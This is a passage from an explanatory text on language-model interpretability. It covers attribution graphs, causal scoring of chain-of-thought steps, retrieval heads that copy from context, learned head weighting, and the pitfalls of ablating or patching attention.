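Cutting attention from the current position to the prompt doesn't stop the prompt from affecting the output through words the model has already produced. When a model translates English into "la femme est arrivée", for example, "woman" can affect "arrivée" through "femme". This matters even more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

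Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence in three steps:

1. For each output token, score all earlier tokens, from both the prompt and the output, with an existing importance measure.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the others by their sum, so that they become shares.
3. Follow every path from the prompt to the output token of interest, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the results.

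If $A$ is the matrix of shares, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The idea resembles attention rollout but follows influence from token to token instead of layer to layer.

Suppose, with invented shares, that "femme" depends 0.8 on "woman" and 0.2 on "arrived", while "arrivée" depends 0.1 on "woman", 0.3 on "arrived" and 0.6 on "femme". The direct influence of "arrived" on "arrivée" is three times that of "woman". The path through "femme" adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to "woman" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to "arrived", so the totals are 0.58 for "woman" and 0.42 for "arrived".

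The example also shows that the method is rough. "Arrivée" needs only the gender of "femme", which comes entirely from "woman", yet the method attributes part of that path to "arrived". Setting negative scores to zero hides context that made an output less likely, such as a condition that rules out an answer. The shares always sum to 1, even for a token the model would have produced whatever came before. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

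The tests applied the method to sentences instead of tokens, with five importance measures, in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, the score was the number of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. Following the indirect paths improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But the score rises when credit is spread evenly over the sentences the problem requires, even if the model did not rely on them equally.

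Deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. The graph did better than direct influence in all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 on two other datasets, by 11%.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure how each step of written reasoning affects later steps. They remove one part of the question or reasoning at a time, keep the remaining text unchanged, and record the change in the average log-probability of every later part. One run measures the effect of a removal on all later parts, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of parts. They then fit a linear model in which each part adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of a later one.

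To test the scores, they removed up to 20% of the parts, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability fell. These results are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and higher numbers are better. The first three models learned to reason by training on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | Qwen3 8B |
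|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part at a time | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Masking, after Bogdan and colleagues | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model (best version) | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Zeroing attention in one layer (best version) | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

Removal had an advantage because the test measures the same kind of change that produced removal's scores. The attention-based method did much worse, but this isn't evidence against attention cuts in general. To save computation, Wei and colleagues set the weights to zero in only one layer and replaced the layers above it with a much smaller network. Information could still reach later positions through the attention layers below that layer.

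Keeping the later text fixed limits what the removals can reveal. If one step calculates 12 and the next repeats it, removing the first may hardly affect the answer, because the 12 is still there. The linear model also can't represent cases where either of two steps is enough on its own. And the method doesn't show what the language model would have written without the missing step, since it might have reached the same answer another way.

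Still, the scores suggest that reliance on the question was high at the start of the reasoning, fell, and rose again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer, but they haven't tested this.

### Heads that copy from the context

The results for individual attention heads are more favourable to attention weights. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answered. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They counted a head as copying a token if it gave its largest weight to that token in the hidden sentence and the model then produced the same token. A head's score is the share of the sentence that it copied,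 averaged over about 600 tests per model.

In every model, only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's result on the task fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads lowered the results much less. With fewer retrieval heads off, a model's answer might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, while with more off, the answer was fluent but made up.

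The same heads mattered outside this artificial task. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, switching them off lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It also hurt performance on reasoning problems when the model wrote out its steps, but hardly affected answers it gave without those steps. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that in newer Qwen and Gemma models, switching off task-specific retrieval heads affected which item the model named next in its reasoning.

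When a model made up an answer with no heads cut, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. A heatmap of these heads can therefore help show when a model is not retrieving its answer from the text.

The copying score is a much stricter test than an attention heatmap because the attended token must also appear in the output. This makes it more reliable, but *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

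A fixed list of retrieval heads is also incomplete. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test at every decoding step. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The set often changed from one token to the next.

Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the heads that were copying, switched those heads off, and ran the step again. This hurt retrieval far more than switching off the same average number of heads from a fixed list or at random. Some other heads then began to copy, but they couldn't make up for the loss. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were off.

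Unsurprisingly, removing the heads about to copy the right token does the most harm. This means attention weights, combined with the output, can identify heads that a particular token depends on, including some that would not show up in an average over many texts.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use experiments to learn how informative each head's attention weights are. If $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to a part $s$ of the input, averaged over the tokens of the response, the score of that part is

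$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the coefficients $\theta_h$ using the effects of hiding random parts of the input. They hide a part by blocking attention to it in every layer and head, so they are fitting attention weights to the results of attention cuts.

Suppose three heads divide most of their attention between a noun and a comma:

| Head | Noun | Comma | Learned coefficient |
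|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.10 | |

If the output depends on the noun and heads 2 and 3 use the comma as a sink, the plain average of the heads' attention weights is wrongly highest for the comma. Hiding commas in many examples would show that the weights of these two heads don't predict changes in the output, so their coefficients would shrink towards zero.

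This works because many errors in raw attention are consistent across texts. A head that often uses a sink or has short value vectors in one text tends to do so in others, so one coefficient can correct for it. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, which supports this explanation.

Once the coefficients are known, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as running the model once. For questions that draw on several documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less important passages from the context, and the model's answers improved.

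A coefficient can't correct an error that varies from one text to another. It also can't show which word's information a hidden state contains, or represent a case where either of two passages would be enough. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head carried the information, because the head may attend to the right words while other heads carry it, as with some of the heads that Mąka and colleagues forced to attend to a noun. The scores explain the model's reliance on a passage only in the sense that they predict well what hiding it would do.

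*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses each head's average attention to an image region to predict the effect of blocking that region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 averages per region. The training examples include only correct answers, so the predictions may be less reliable for wrong answers, when an explanation would often be most useful.

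### Backup heads and unfamiliar states

A cut that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model didn't use the link. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes backup heads that become active only when a researcher disables others. The heads that began to copy in the experiment by Lin and colleagues are an example. The problem is simpler in the subject-verb model with two routes, where the second route was already in use before the cut. In both cases, a researcher has to block several heads or layers together to see the effect, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

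A large effect can also be misleading, because a cut can put the model in an internal state that never occurred in training. The same objection applies to unnatural inputs. Setting a head's output to zero removes even the part that is the same for every text, and later layers may depend on that part. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng note that this only partly solves the problem, and that nobody has a principled way to tell when an unusual state makes a result invalid.

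Cutting attention adds a further difficulty because the remaining weights are rescaled. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) avoids much of this problem by letting a position attend only to itself and the first token. The freed attention can then go to the first token, which already serves as an attention sink for many heads when there is nothing to retrieve.

Patching between two natural prompts disrupts the model even less, because the model itself produced every copied vector. The combination of vectors can still be new, as when a head's output from the sentence about the tired animal is copied into a run where every other vector comes from the sentence about the wide street. The copied vector is less likely to conflict with the rest of the run when the two prompts differ in fewer words.
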